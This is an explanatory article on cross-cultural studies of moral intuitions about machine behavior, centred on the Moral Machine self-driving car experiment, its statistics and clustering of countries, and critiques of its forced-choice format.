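# Cross-cultural evidence on moral intuitions about machine behavior

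## How moral judgments are compared across societies

Cross-cultural research on moral intuitions about machine behavior studies how people in different societies judge what machines do, or should do, when human lives or interests are at stake. A moral intuition is a quick judgment that something is right or wrong, made without deliberate reasoning. The machines include self-driving cars, programs that give moral advice, and systems that help officials or companies make decisions about people. Companies build such systems in a few countries and sell them in many, so it matters which moral expectations their users share.

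Most of the methods come from moral psychology, anthropology and economics, and so do most of the disputes about them.

### Five kinds of evidence

In a dilemma study, participants read or see an imagined case and pick one of the options the researchers wrote. On the Moral Machine website, for example, visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare. These choices don't show what participants would do in a real emergency, or whether they would have preferred an option that wasn't offered.

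In a moral questionnaire, participants rate general statements ("people should respect their elders") rather than stories, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Researchers then average related items into a score, which reflects both how strongly a person endorses a principle in the abstract and how they tend to use rating scales.

Anthropologists have lived in many societies that have never taken part in a survey, and have written long descriptions of them. Other researchers can code these ethnographies by marking whether each one reports a given rule or belief. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, mentions one project that used an electronic archive of ethnographies to study supernatural explanations in 114 societies. But coders only have what the ethnographer thought worth writing down. If an ethnography never mentions a rule, the society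 may have lacked it, or the ethnographer may have been interested in something else.

Economic games use real money. In the Ultimatum Game, one anonymous player offers another part of a sum. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; if not, both get nothing. In the Dictator Game, the second player cannot refuse, so the offer measures willingness to share with a stranger. An Ultimatum offer also depends on the first player's guess about what the second will accept, and a refusal shows that someone will give up money to punish unfairness. These games measure behavior, but in a situation few people meet in ordinary life.

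Opinion surveys put the same questions to a sample chosen to resemble a whole national population, and this sampling is their main strength. However, the answers are only stated opinions, sometimes about things respondents had never considered before the interview.

### The trouble with WEIRD samples

For decades psychologists drew conclusions about "people" from a small part of humanity. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called this group WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population.

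Henrich and colleagues allow that a narrow sample can represent humans in general if people everywhere are similar on the trait being studied, or if the sample falls near the middle of the human range. They argue that WEIRD samples often fall at the extremes of that range.

In the Ultimatum Game, for example, students in industrialized countries typically offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s, researchers were treating this as evidence of universal, evolved motives. One team built an evolutionary model of the game and found that it matched the students' behavior only if players could learn how their partners had treated others. The team concluded that human fairness had evolved in a world where reputation mattered.

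Anthropologists and economists later ran the games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and subsistence farmers. In a comparison of 15 populations, American adults made the highest average Dictator offers, nearly double those of the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, and the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. People in some of the smallest societies made low offers and refused none, much as the model without reputation had predicted. In almost half the societies, people turned down offers for being too generous, which the students had not done, so a model meant to explain human behavior in general had explained only that of undergraduates.

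Henrich and colleagues expect the full list of psychological similarities across societies to be long, but they doubt that anyone can draw it up from WEIRD samples. They also warn against ranking societies on a single scale from WEIRD to non-WEIRD.

Psychology studies still rely mostly on Western participants. Awad counted 69 samples in *Psychological Science* from early 2023 and found that 9% were non-Western, compared with 10% in 2014 and 2017. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,293 samples in five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Of these, 67.6% came from Western countries and 1.2% from Africa, while the articles named no country for another 13.1%. Recruiting in non-Western countries only partly solves the problem. Awad points out that highly educated people there tend to resemble Western participants, so a study that reaches mainly educated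 people who are online can make societies look more alike than they are.

### Three claims inside the word "universal"

Suppose researchers ask people in many countries whether a young passenger on a full bus should give up their seat to an elderly passenger. Calling the resulting moral judgment universal could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim of universality is that every society shares a concern, such as whether age matters in deciding which passengers should sit. This could be true even if some societies thought grandparents should stand so that tired schoolchildren could sit. A stronger claim is that societies also share a direction, with more people in every society favoring giving the seat to the older passenger than opposing it. The strongest claim is that every society holds the view equally firmly. If one country averages 4.6 on a five-point scale and another 3.7, the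 view varies in strength and this claim is false.

Much of the disagreement between universalists and relativists in moral psychology comes from switching between different senses of "universal". *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) describes the anthropologist Richard Shweder's theory of three ethics, which center on the individual's rights, the community's order and the sacred. Shweder considers all three universal but holds that cultures give them very different weight. These claims are compatible because the universality is of the weakest kind.

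In survey data, the second claim can hold while the third fails. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared trust in science across 60 countries on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.05 in India and 8.92 in Libya, a very large gap by the standards of social science, yet the average was above the midpoint in every country. The same data could support a headline about a global divide over science or one about global trust in it.

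### The World Values Survey and cultural distance

Those figures come from the World Values Survey, the source researchers use most to relate a moral judgment to a country's wider culture. The survey has gathered the views of over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. Its questions cover many topics, including family, religion, work, politics and trust. Teams repeat the survey in waves, with the eighth planned for 2024 to 2026.

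The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to a map with two axes, which *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* summarizes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular-rational values, which put less weight on all of these. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions). A country's position is its average on each axis.

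Two dimensions leave out a lot, and an average hides how the answers spread. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, proposed a measure that uses the spread as well. They borrowed a statistic from population genetics and treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. For one question, the cultural distance between two populations is

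F = (H_total − H_within) / H_total

where H_total is the chance that two people drawn from the pooled populations give different answers, and H_within is the same chance for two people from the same population. If both populations answer alike, F is 0. If everyone in one answers yes and everyone in the other answers no, F is 1. Averaging over all the questions gives the overall distance.

If two thirds of people in country A and one third in country B answer yes, the pooled population is evenly split and H_total is 0.50. Within each country, two random people give different answers with probability 0.44, so F is about 0.11. This is close to the distance of 0.115 between the United States and Japan, which Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries. Canada is nearest to the United States at 0.026 and Egypt is farthest at 0.234, with China at 0.150.

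Two countries can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and about equally far from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, larger than the distance between the United States and Egypt.

F also can't be used to tell whether two countries lean the same way. If 90% of one country and 60% of another answer yes, both have clear majorities for yes, but F is 0.12, about the same as in the example with opposed majorities. Nor does F measure how firmly people hold a view. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important" because people in some countries favor the ends of a scale whatever the question, and the researchers couldn't separate that habit from real conviction using the data.

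### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

Habits of answering are one part of a larger difficulty. Comparing scores across countries makes sense only under measurement invariance, that is, if the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each population. Statisticians test for this by treating each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

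Suppose the bus question is one of several items in a questionnaire about respect for the old. That respect is the attitude, which researchers want to know about but cannot observe directly. An item's loading is how strongly the answer to it tracks the attitude. Its intercept is the answer a person would tend to give at the zero point of the attitude scale.

The first level of invariance requires the same items to group together in every country. It fails if people in one country see giving up a seat as a matter of physical strength, so that their answers correlate with their views on helping the sick and not with the other items about age. With this level alone, researchers can say that a concern has a similar structure in two countries, but they can't yet compare any numbers.

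The second level also requires loadings to be equal across countries. Where hardly anyone takes a bus, answers to the bus item may be only loosely related to respect for the old, which would give the item a low loading. If the loadings match, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether respect for the old rises more steeply with religious belief in one country than in another.

Only the third level of measurement invariance, which adds equal intercepts, permits a comparison of averages. For example, in a city where the law reserves seats for the old, nearly everyone might agree with an item about giving them seats, including people who have no special regard for the elderly. If the law raises answers by half a point, the city will score half a point higher on that item than a city without the law where people have the same underlying attitude. Any ranking of countries by average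 scores assumes this third level, and moral questionnaires often fail the test for it.

Passing a test of scalar invariance doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across countries. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, all the intercepts rise together, and researchers can mistake the habit for a difference in attitude.

### Galton's problem

Researchers usually want to explain differences between societies as well as describe them, for example by showing that richer or more religious countries judge a certain way. Such explanations face an objection that the statistician Francis Galton raised in 1889. *Neighbours and relatives* (Bromham and Yaxley, 2023) recounts that Galton wanted to know how far the societies in a comparison were independent, since some might have taken a custom from a common source and be "duplicate copies of the same original".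 Neighbors and cultural relatives share traits, so 60 countries are not 60 separate pieces of evidence. The paper gives the example of Nobel prizes, which correlate across countries with IKEA stores. Both are common in northern Europe, and counting each country there separately makes a single regional pattern look like a general rule.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often analyses that treat nations as independent find false relationships. They generated artificial data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection, but nations resembled their neighbors or those with shared cultural ancestry. An ordinary analysis should find a false relationship 5% of the time. The rate rose to as much as 77% when neighbors strongly resembled each other, and to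 36% when nations with shared ancestry did. Controlling for continent, the usual remedy, still left a 35% false positive rate in the geographical case. Models that let nations resemble each other in proportion to their geographic or linguistic closeness did much better.

Few researchers had tried even the weak remedies. Among 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, 8% included any analysis with such a control. Claessens and colleagues then reanalyzed 12 published correlations, and six became compatible with no relationship. They add that they tested only the simplest version of each finding, so the original claims may survive a fuller analysis.

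Galton's problem casts doubt on explanations of why societies share a moral judgment. If people in all 60 countries favor giving the old passenger the seat, that description is accurate however the custom spread, but it doesn't show that the societies arrived at the rule separately. Anthropologists have tried to get around this problem by choosing their cases. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 cultures, leaves out closely related cultures, but this makes the sample smaller and doesn't remove every connection.

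### What an average says about a person

Suppose one country averages 3.8 and another 3.5 on a five-point scale of support for some moral rule, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. With samples of a thousand people, the difference is far too large to be chance, and a map would show the countries in different colors. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between two people drawn at random, one from each country, averages 0.3 in favor of the higher country, with a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. The person from the lower-scoring country is therefore the more supportive of the two in about 40% of pairs, compared with 50% if the countries were identical.

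Hanel and colleagues used answers from 86,272 people to compare groups on 22 variables, including values and moral attitudes. They grouped people by country, religion, gender, age, education and income. On average, the distributions of any two groups overlapped by more than 90%. Countries also vary internally. Muthukrishna and colleagues measured an average cultural distance of 0.11 between regions of India, about the same as between the United States and Japan, and 0.01 between regions of the United States.

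Small national differences can matter when average scores are near the midpoint of the scale. In the example, about 84% of people in one country and 73% in the other score above the midpoint of 3, which indicates support, so the same rule suits the majority in both. If both averages were 0.6 lower, at 3.2 and 2.9, the overlap between the countries would be the same, but only about 60% of people in the first country and 45% in the second would be supportive. A single rule would then go against the majority in one of them.

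## The Moral Machine experiment and its three groups of countries

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when someone would die whatever it did. The site began in English, added nine more languages within a year and went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. An earlier manuscript by Awad and colleagues reports over 2.3 million visitors.

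### What visitors saw

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course and another shows what happens if it swerves, and a different group dies in each. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. They see only the pictures unless they click a button to open a written description.

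Each group has one to five members drawn from 20 characters, including babies in strollers, doctors, executives, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. The researchers wanted to measure preferences on nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

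Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two dealt with each of the six character attributes, and one was completely random. A program also randomly varied the three features of the situation in every dilemma. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

The program matched the two groups closely, so that they differed mainly in the attribute being tested. In a gender dilemma, a female doctor faced a male doctor and a girl faced a boy. In an age dilemma, children faced adults or elderly people, or adults faced elderly people, so "young" means "younger". In a dilemma about numbers, one side had the same characters as the other plus one to four more, and each extra could be any character, including a cat. For social status, the published analysis used only dilemmas with executives and homeless people.

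Visitors had to pick one of the two outcomes. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent wish to treat lives unequally to this format. After each session, the site showed visitors how their choices compared with everyone else's and invited them to take a survey about themselves. The site had other sections, including one with classic trolley dilemmas, but the results below come only from the dilemmas just described.

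### How to read an effect of 0.49

Awad and colleagues measured the influence of each attribute with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of being spared that one attribute brings, averaged over all the others. For age, the formula is

AMCE = Σ w(s) × [P(spared | younger, s) − P(spared | older, s)]

Here s is one combination of the other attributes, such as pedestrians who are crossing on a red light and will die unless the car swerves. The term in brackets is the difference that age makes in that combination. The combination's weight is w(s), and all the weights add up to 1. If there were only two combinations, with equal weights, and the younger group had an advantage of 0.40 in one and 0.58 in the other, the AMCE would be 0.49.

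The AMCE for age was 0.49. Every age dilemma pits a younger group against an older one, and only one group survives, so the two survival probabilities add up to 1. If p is the probability that the younger group survives, then p − (1 − p) = 0.49, and p = 0.745. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices. The same conversion, (1 + AMCE) / 2, works for the other attributes because the analysis always compares two groups that differ on the attribute.

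An AMCE of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group in about 75% of choices. It doesn't measure the share of people who prefer to save the young, so neither 49% nor 75% should be read that way. The AMCE would be the same if three quarters of visitors always spared the younger group and the rest never did, or if every visitor spared it three times out of four.

### The global ranking

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and younger characters over older ones. The next strongest were for sparing pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally, executives over homeless people, fit characters over large ones, females over males, and pedestrians over passengers. The preference for letting the car stay on course was weakest, with an AMCE of 0.06, or 53 choices in 100.

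The preference for larger groups grew with each additional character. Its overall AMCE was about the same as the effect of two extra characters.

Awad and colleagues also used the random dilemmas to rank individual characters, comparing how often each survived alone with how often a lone adult man or woman did. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, with the girl's chance of survival 0.15 higher than the adult's. The dog, the criminal and the cat ranked lowest, in descending order. So visitors were slightly more willing to spare a dog than a criminal, even though their strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets.

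The preferences ran in the same direction on phones and desktop computers, for dilemmas early and late in a session, and when the analysis included only each visitor's first completed session. Visitors who opened the written description showed larger effects, which suggests that unclear pictures made the preferences look weaker than they were.

The ranking depends more on the design. For most of the experiment, every dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one. Late in the project, the researchers added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young against young, but left them out of the main results. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the AMCEs for age, species, gender, fitness and status, leave the AMCE for number unchanged, and increase the three that describe the situation.

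Age would then fall to about 0.25, near the bottom of the range that countries show for legal crossing. Obeying the signal would probably outrank youth, which would change which three preferences are strongest. The researchers reasonably consider such a comparison unfair to the character attributes, because visitors' choices between young and old would not have changed. But the claim that people care more about age than about the law depends partly on which dilemmas the website generated.

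### No reversal between kinds of people

Of the visitors, 492,921 answered the survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. The researchers compared contrasting groups on each characteristic, such as men and women or the most progressive and most conservative quarters, and calculated all nine AMCEs for each group. All the AMCEs were positive. For instance, both men and women favored sparing female characters, although women did so more strongly.

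In a regression that included all six characteristics, the differences were small, all below 0.1, and were largest for gender and religiosity. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is theoretically interesting but not essential information for policymakers.

This is good evidence that broad groups of people lean the same way, at least among those who chose to visit the website, most of whom were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. But the researchers split the visitors by one characteristic at a time and pooled all countries, so they would not have seen a reversal among, for example, older women in one region.

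### From 130 countries to three clusters

To compare societies, Awad and colleagues grouped visitors by country, using the location of each visitor's internet connection. They kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. These countries' samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

Estimates for the smallest countries are rough. If 101 people each complete one session, they make 202 choices about age. If the true rate of sparing the younger group is 74.5%, chance alone could easily move the country's result by six percentage points in either direction, while the whole range across countries is only about ten points.

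The researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each country and then standardized them:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the country's AMCE on one attribute, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that AMCE across the 130 countries. If a country has a z-score of 1 on age, its preference for the young is one standard deviation stronger than average.

The researchers then measured how far apart each pair of countries was using Euclidean distance, which extends the ordinary distance between two points on a map to nine dimensions. They squared the difference between the two countries' z-scores on each attribute, added up the nine squares and took the square root. Two countries that differ by 1 on every attribute are 3 apart, and so are two that differ by 3 on a single attribute and agree on the rest.

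Finally, a program grouped the countries by Ward's method. It started with 130 groups of one country each and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups, until one group remained. The mergers form a tree, and Awad and colleagues labeled its three largest branches Western, Eastern and Southern.

Standardizing gives all nine attributes the same influence on the result, including those on which countries barely differ. The most extreme countries differ by about five choices in 100 on staying versus swerving, and by about 20 in 100 on humans versus pets. After standardization both attributes have a standard deviation of 1, so a small difference on the first can separate two countries as much as a large difference on the second.

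### Who belongs to which cluster

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Scandinavian and English-speaking countries form separate subgroups within it. The Eastern cluster contains Confucian societies such as Japan, China and Taiwan, and Islamic ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, as well as France and several territories with historical ties to France.

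The labels describe the countries in each group only loosely. The paper's supplement divides the tree more finely, into nine groups, and places Brazil with Poland and Russia on the Western branch. Singapore and Sri Lanka are in a group with Germany and Norway, and Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar are in one with the United States. On the Southern branch, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Mongolia are in the same group as France, while Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines are in the Latin American group. India and Armenia are on the Eastern branch.

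Awad and colleagues compared these nine groups with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey. They measured purity, the share of countries that belong to the most common cultural region in their group. Purity was 0.589, so about four countries in ten were in a group where another region was the most common. When they required each group to match a different region, the share was 0.542. Both figures were far higher than in 1,000 random groupings, so moral preferences on the website follow culture to some extent.

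Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters. Spain is in the Western cluster near Portugal, away from Spanish-speaking Latin America. The researchers also found much the same clusters when they excluded every response for which the visitor had read the scenario's written description. The small changes were mostly among countries with French ties.

The choice of method matters somewhat more. The researchers compared Ward's method with two other rules for merging groups and with K-means, which doesn't build a tree, using two indices of how compact and well separated the groups were. On one index, Ward's method beat the other merging rules for any number of groups below 20 but did worse than K-means. On the other, a rival merging rule did best for any number below ten. Ward's method is a reasonable choice given these results, but nothing in them suggests that the world falls naturally into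 three moral regions, though three is a convenient place to cut the tree.

### What a low score means

Compared with the other two clusters, the Southern cluster has a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and much stronger preferences for sparing female and fit characters. Its preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are also strong, while the Eastern cluster's are weak. The Western cluster has a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. Only the preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over those crossing illegally are about equally strong in all three.

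These comparisons use standardized scores, or z-scores, which show a country's position relative to other countries. A z-score of zero means an average preference, and a negative score means a weaker preference than average. Neither shows which option visitors preferred. Suppose the average AMCE for age across countries is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A country with an AMCE of 0.40 then has a z-score of −2. Visitors from that country still spared the younger group in 70 of 100 choices, even though the score looks like strong opposition to saving the young on a chart.

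In their supplement, Awad and colleagues also plot the countries' AMCEs before standardization. The table shows the approximate ranges from those plots and the choices they correspond to.

| Preference | Country AMCEs | Choices in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65 to 85 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 to 80 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63 to 73 |
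| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60 to 75 |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53 to 63 |
| Females over males | 0 to 0.3 | 50 to 65 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50 to 60 |
| Staying over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50 to 55 |

On the first five preferences, all countries lean the same way, and even those with the weakest preference are well clear of an even split. The first author, Edmond Awad, told the World Economic Forum (2018) that people everywhere broadly agreed on the main preferences but differed in how strongly they held them.

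The last three preferences are less secure because they almost disappear in some countries. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Azim Shariff, another of the researchers, says that no place reversed any of the nine preferences on average. But the article reports a preference for female characters in "nearly all countries", so there may be exceptions.

Journalists have sometimes mistaken a relative score for an absolute one. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that France ranked 2nd for sparing women and Germany 74th, and that Eastern countries had no preference for saving women. The ranks may be correct, but a country ranked 74th can still have a clear preference for sparing women. If nearly all countries favored female characters, most Eastern countries must have too.

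The same problem affects the public results website, where anyone can compare a country's nine Moral Machine preferences with the world average. Scores from 0 to 1 on such a scale come from a different formula:

score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A score of 0.00 marks the country with the weakest preference, and 1.00 the one with the strongest. A score of 0.00 does not mean that a country is indifferent or prefers to spare the old. If AMCEs for age run from 0.40 to 0.60, the country at 0.40 scores 0.00, although participants there still spared the younger group 70 times in 100.

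### What goes with the differences

Awad and colleagues then looked for features of a country that correlate with its preferences. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the countries come in the same order in both rankings and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Moral Machine result | Feature of the country | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more characters | Individualism | 0.50 | 87 |
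| Sparing the young | Individualism | 0.43 | 87 |
| Sparing legal crossers | Rule of law | 0.30 | 122 |
| Sparing legal crossers | Income per person | 0.34 | 110 |
| Sparing higher status | Economic inequality | 0.41 | 98 |
| Sparing females | Women's health and survival | 0.29 | 104 |
| Distance from US preferences | Cultural distance from the US | 0.49 | 72 |

The individualism scores come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who based them largely on a survey of IBM employees around the world. They rate how far people see themselves as individuals who look after themselves and their immediate families, rather than as members of a close group. Awad and colleagues suggest that collectivistic cultures put less weight on sparing the young because they teach respect for older people.

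"The Moral Machine experiment" suggests that people in countries with weak institutions may judge jaywalkers less harshly because they see rules broken often and without punishment. The relationship is small. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with an AMCE for sparing lawful pedestrians that is 3.4 percentage points higher, or fewer than two extra choices in 100 to spare them.

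The measure of women's health and survival combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which reveals the abortion or killing of girls. Visitors from countries where women fare better on this measure favored female characters more strongly. The researchers read this as a sign that societies which value women's lives less in health and at birth also value them less in their choices on the website.

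The last row of the table uses the cultural distance that Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated from the World Values Survey. People in countries with survey answers similar to Americans' also tend to make similar choices to Americans in the Moral Machine. Since the website's visitors were not a representative sample, Awad and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that the website measured real cultural differences. This is probably their best evidence of that, because random clicking could not have produced the pattern.

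But a ρ of 0.49 leaves much unexplained. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance from the United States together accounted for 18% of the variation in how much countries' preferences differed from American ones. Every distance is also measured from the United States, so the result is weak evidence of how other countries compare with one another.

The correlations don't establish causes, and Awad and colleagues say they don't try to identify any. They offer three possible explanations for the correlation with economic inequality. Living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or a society's egalitarian norms may influence both its incomes and its members' choices on the website. The third explanation, given in the supplement, is sampling bias. Wealthy people may be especially overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries, and they may be sparing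 characters like themselves.

Countries that more strongly favor sparing more characters also tend to more strongly favor sparing younger ones (a correlation of 0.65), so the links between these two preferences and individualism are not independent findings.

Galton's problem applies here too. Awad and colleagues report that several of their correlations hold after controlling for other social and economic features, and that the link with cultural distance holds after controlling for distance from the United States. The distance control doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't account for how close countries such as Japan and South Korea are to each other. This matters because, in the same data, countries whose populations share more ancestry with that of the United States had preferences closer to American ones (ρ = 0.58).

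In every country that Awad and colleagues analyzed, visitors spared the larger group and the younger group in roughly 70 to 80% of choices. They consider these two preferences the most important for policymakers, and warn that differences in them between individualistic and collectivistic cultures may be an important obstacle to a universal machine ethics. Yet a carmaker that followed the majority would write the same two rules everywhere. Rules about gender, or about passengers and pedestrians, would be harder to justify this way, because in some countries the choices were split almost evenly. A majority also doesn't settle what the rule should be. Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving, for example, prohibits any distinction by age.

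## Whether forced choices show what people want from self-driving cars

Some visitors to the Moral Machine may have thought that a car should ignore a pedestrian's age, but the website gave them only two options and no way to say so. The psychologists Bigman and Gray argued that this format produced the apparent wish to rank lives, and they tested the idea by giving people a third answer.

### Adding a third answer

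Their first study surveyed 2,352 people, half American and half British, from samples roughly matched to each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except species. About half, chosen at random, had to pick one of two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

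When people had two options, their answers closely matched those on the website, and 87.7% saved women over men. When they were given a third option, to treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose it. These results are compatible, because someone who leans very slightly toward saving women still counts toward the 87.7%, even if they would be appalled by a car that acted on that preference.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports figures from the study's supplement showing that the third option, treating both groups equally, changed answers less for some attributes than for others. When forced to choose, 96.1% saved children over elderly people. With the third option, 22.2% still did and 77.3% chose equal treatment. For group size, 99.6% saved the larger group when forced to choose, and 60.0% still did with the third option.

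"Treat equally" was also the only answer that didn't mention killing, so some participants may have imagined that nobody would die. In a second study, with 843 Americans, this option therefore stated that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

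On the number of lives saved, the supplement apparently gives 81.6% for saving more and 17.9% for equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, suggests that these figures are swapped. That seems unlikely, because Bigman and Gray call lawfulness the only substantial departure from the first study, and a rise from 39.7% to 81.6% for equal treatment would have been a much larger one.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car. But this was also a forced choice, and it grouped the personal features together, so a participant who wanted cars to favor children but not the rich had to accept both preferences or neither.

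### The reply and the sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They objected to the wording of the third option, since a car that treats children and elderly people equally could just as accurately be described as killing them indiscriminately. They noted that the second study's more explicit wording had lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

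They also argued that visitors to the website could have shown that they were indifferent to age by choosing on another basis, such as always letting the car stay on course. If millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine attributes. This is true, but it is a lot to expect visitors to work out a consistent policy and apply it to pictures of babies and grandmothers.

The reply's main evidence came from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders. The one for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant age should not count. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying versus swerving. Users clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally.

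Users' answers to the dilemmas and the sliders clearly differed only on social status. In the dilemmas, users tended to spare executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often chose to treat the two equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on. For social status, they concede Bigman and Gray's argument.

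The sliders are a seriously flawed test of equality because they didn't start at the midpoint. A program placed each one at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's own choices. Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not want to contradict the choices they have just made. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but only 190,862 moved the least used one. About two thirds left that slider at the program's estimate, perhaps because they agreed with it or didn't care.

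Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only users who had moved the relevant slider. The starting positions also can't explain the whole result. The status slider would typically have started on the executives' side, yet users often moved it to the middle. They mostly didn't move the age slider there.

### What an equal car would do

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equal treatment" means impartiality, which rules out certain reasons for a decision but doesn't determine the decision. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man would die if it swerved. A car that always stays on course kills the woman, while a car that chooses at random gives each of them an even chance of surviving. Both cars are impartial because neither takes gender into account.

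The choice of rule also affects how many people die. If one person is on one side and three are on the other, choosing at random kills two people on average, while saving the larger group kills one. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child and could swerve to avoid one or the other, staying on course kills both.

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people dilemmas about gender, status and age, with a third, impartial option that followed one of three explicit rules. Participants chose this option 76.1% of the time when the car would stay on course, 67.0% when it would choose at random, and 61.1% when it would alternate between the two kinds of victim. How often they chose it also varied between the gender, status and age dilemmas. The table compares these results with Bigman and Gray's reworded second study and with the sliders.

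| Attribute | Equal treatment, reworded question | Impartial option, explicit rule | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favor the young |
| Legal crossing | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Favor the lawful |
| Number | 17.9% | Not asked | Favor the larger group |

Bigman and Gray are right that forced choices mislead about gender, fitness and status, because people choose equal treatment whenever they can. Most people want the car to save more lives even when they have another option. The remaining dispute is about age. Support for equal treatment fell from 77.3% to 61.1% and then to 41.2% as the questions stated more explicitly what the car would do. The last figure comes from 102 participants and could easily be off by ten points. Still, the two-option format alone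 doesn't seem to explain the preference for saving children.

### Outside the United States and Britain

Bigman and Gray accept that preferences may vary across cultures, but argue that two-option dilemmas would miss a preference for equality anywhere. To learn whether people in China or Brazil have that preference, researchers would need to give them the option of treating people equally. The closest studies outside the West offered a different option.

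In *Delegating Moral Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao, Blayac and Willinger (2025) let participants in China hand the decision to someone else. Most did, whoever the delegate was, apparently to avoid the moral burden. Yet the option didn't significantly change the trade-offs people made, which still favored larger groups, babies, pregnant women, doctors and law-abiding victims. This is some evidence that reluctant participants don't distort the results of forced choices. But someone who refuses to choose between a doctor and another person doesn't necessarily want the car to ignore occupations.

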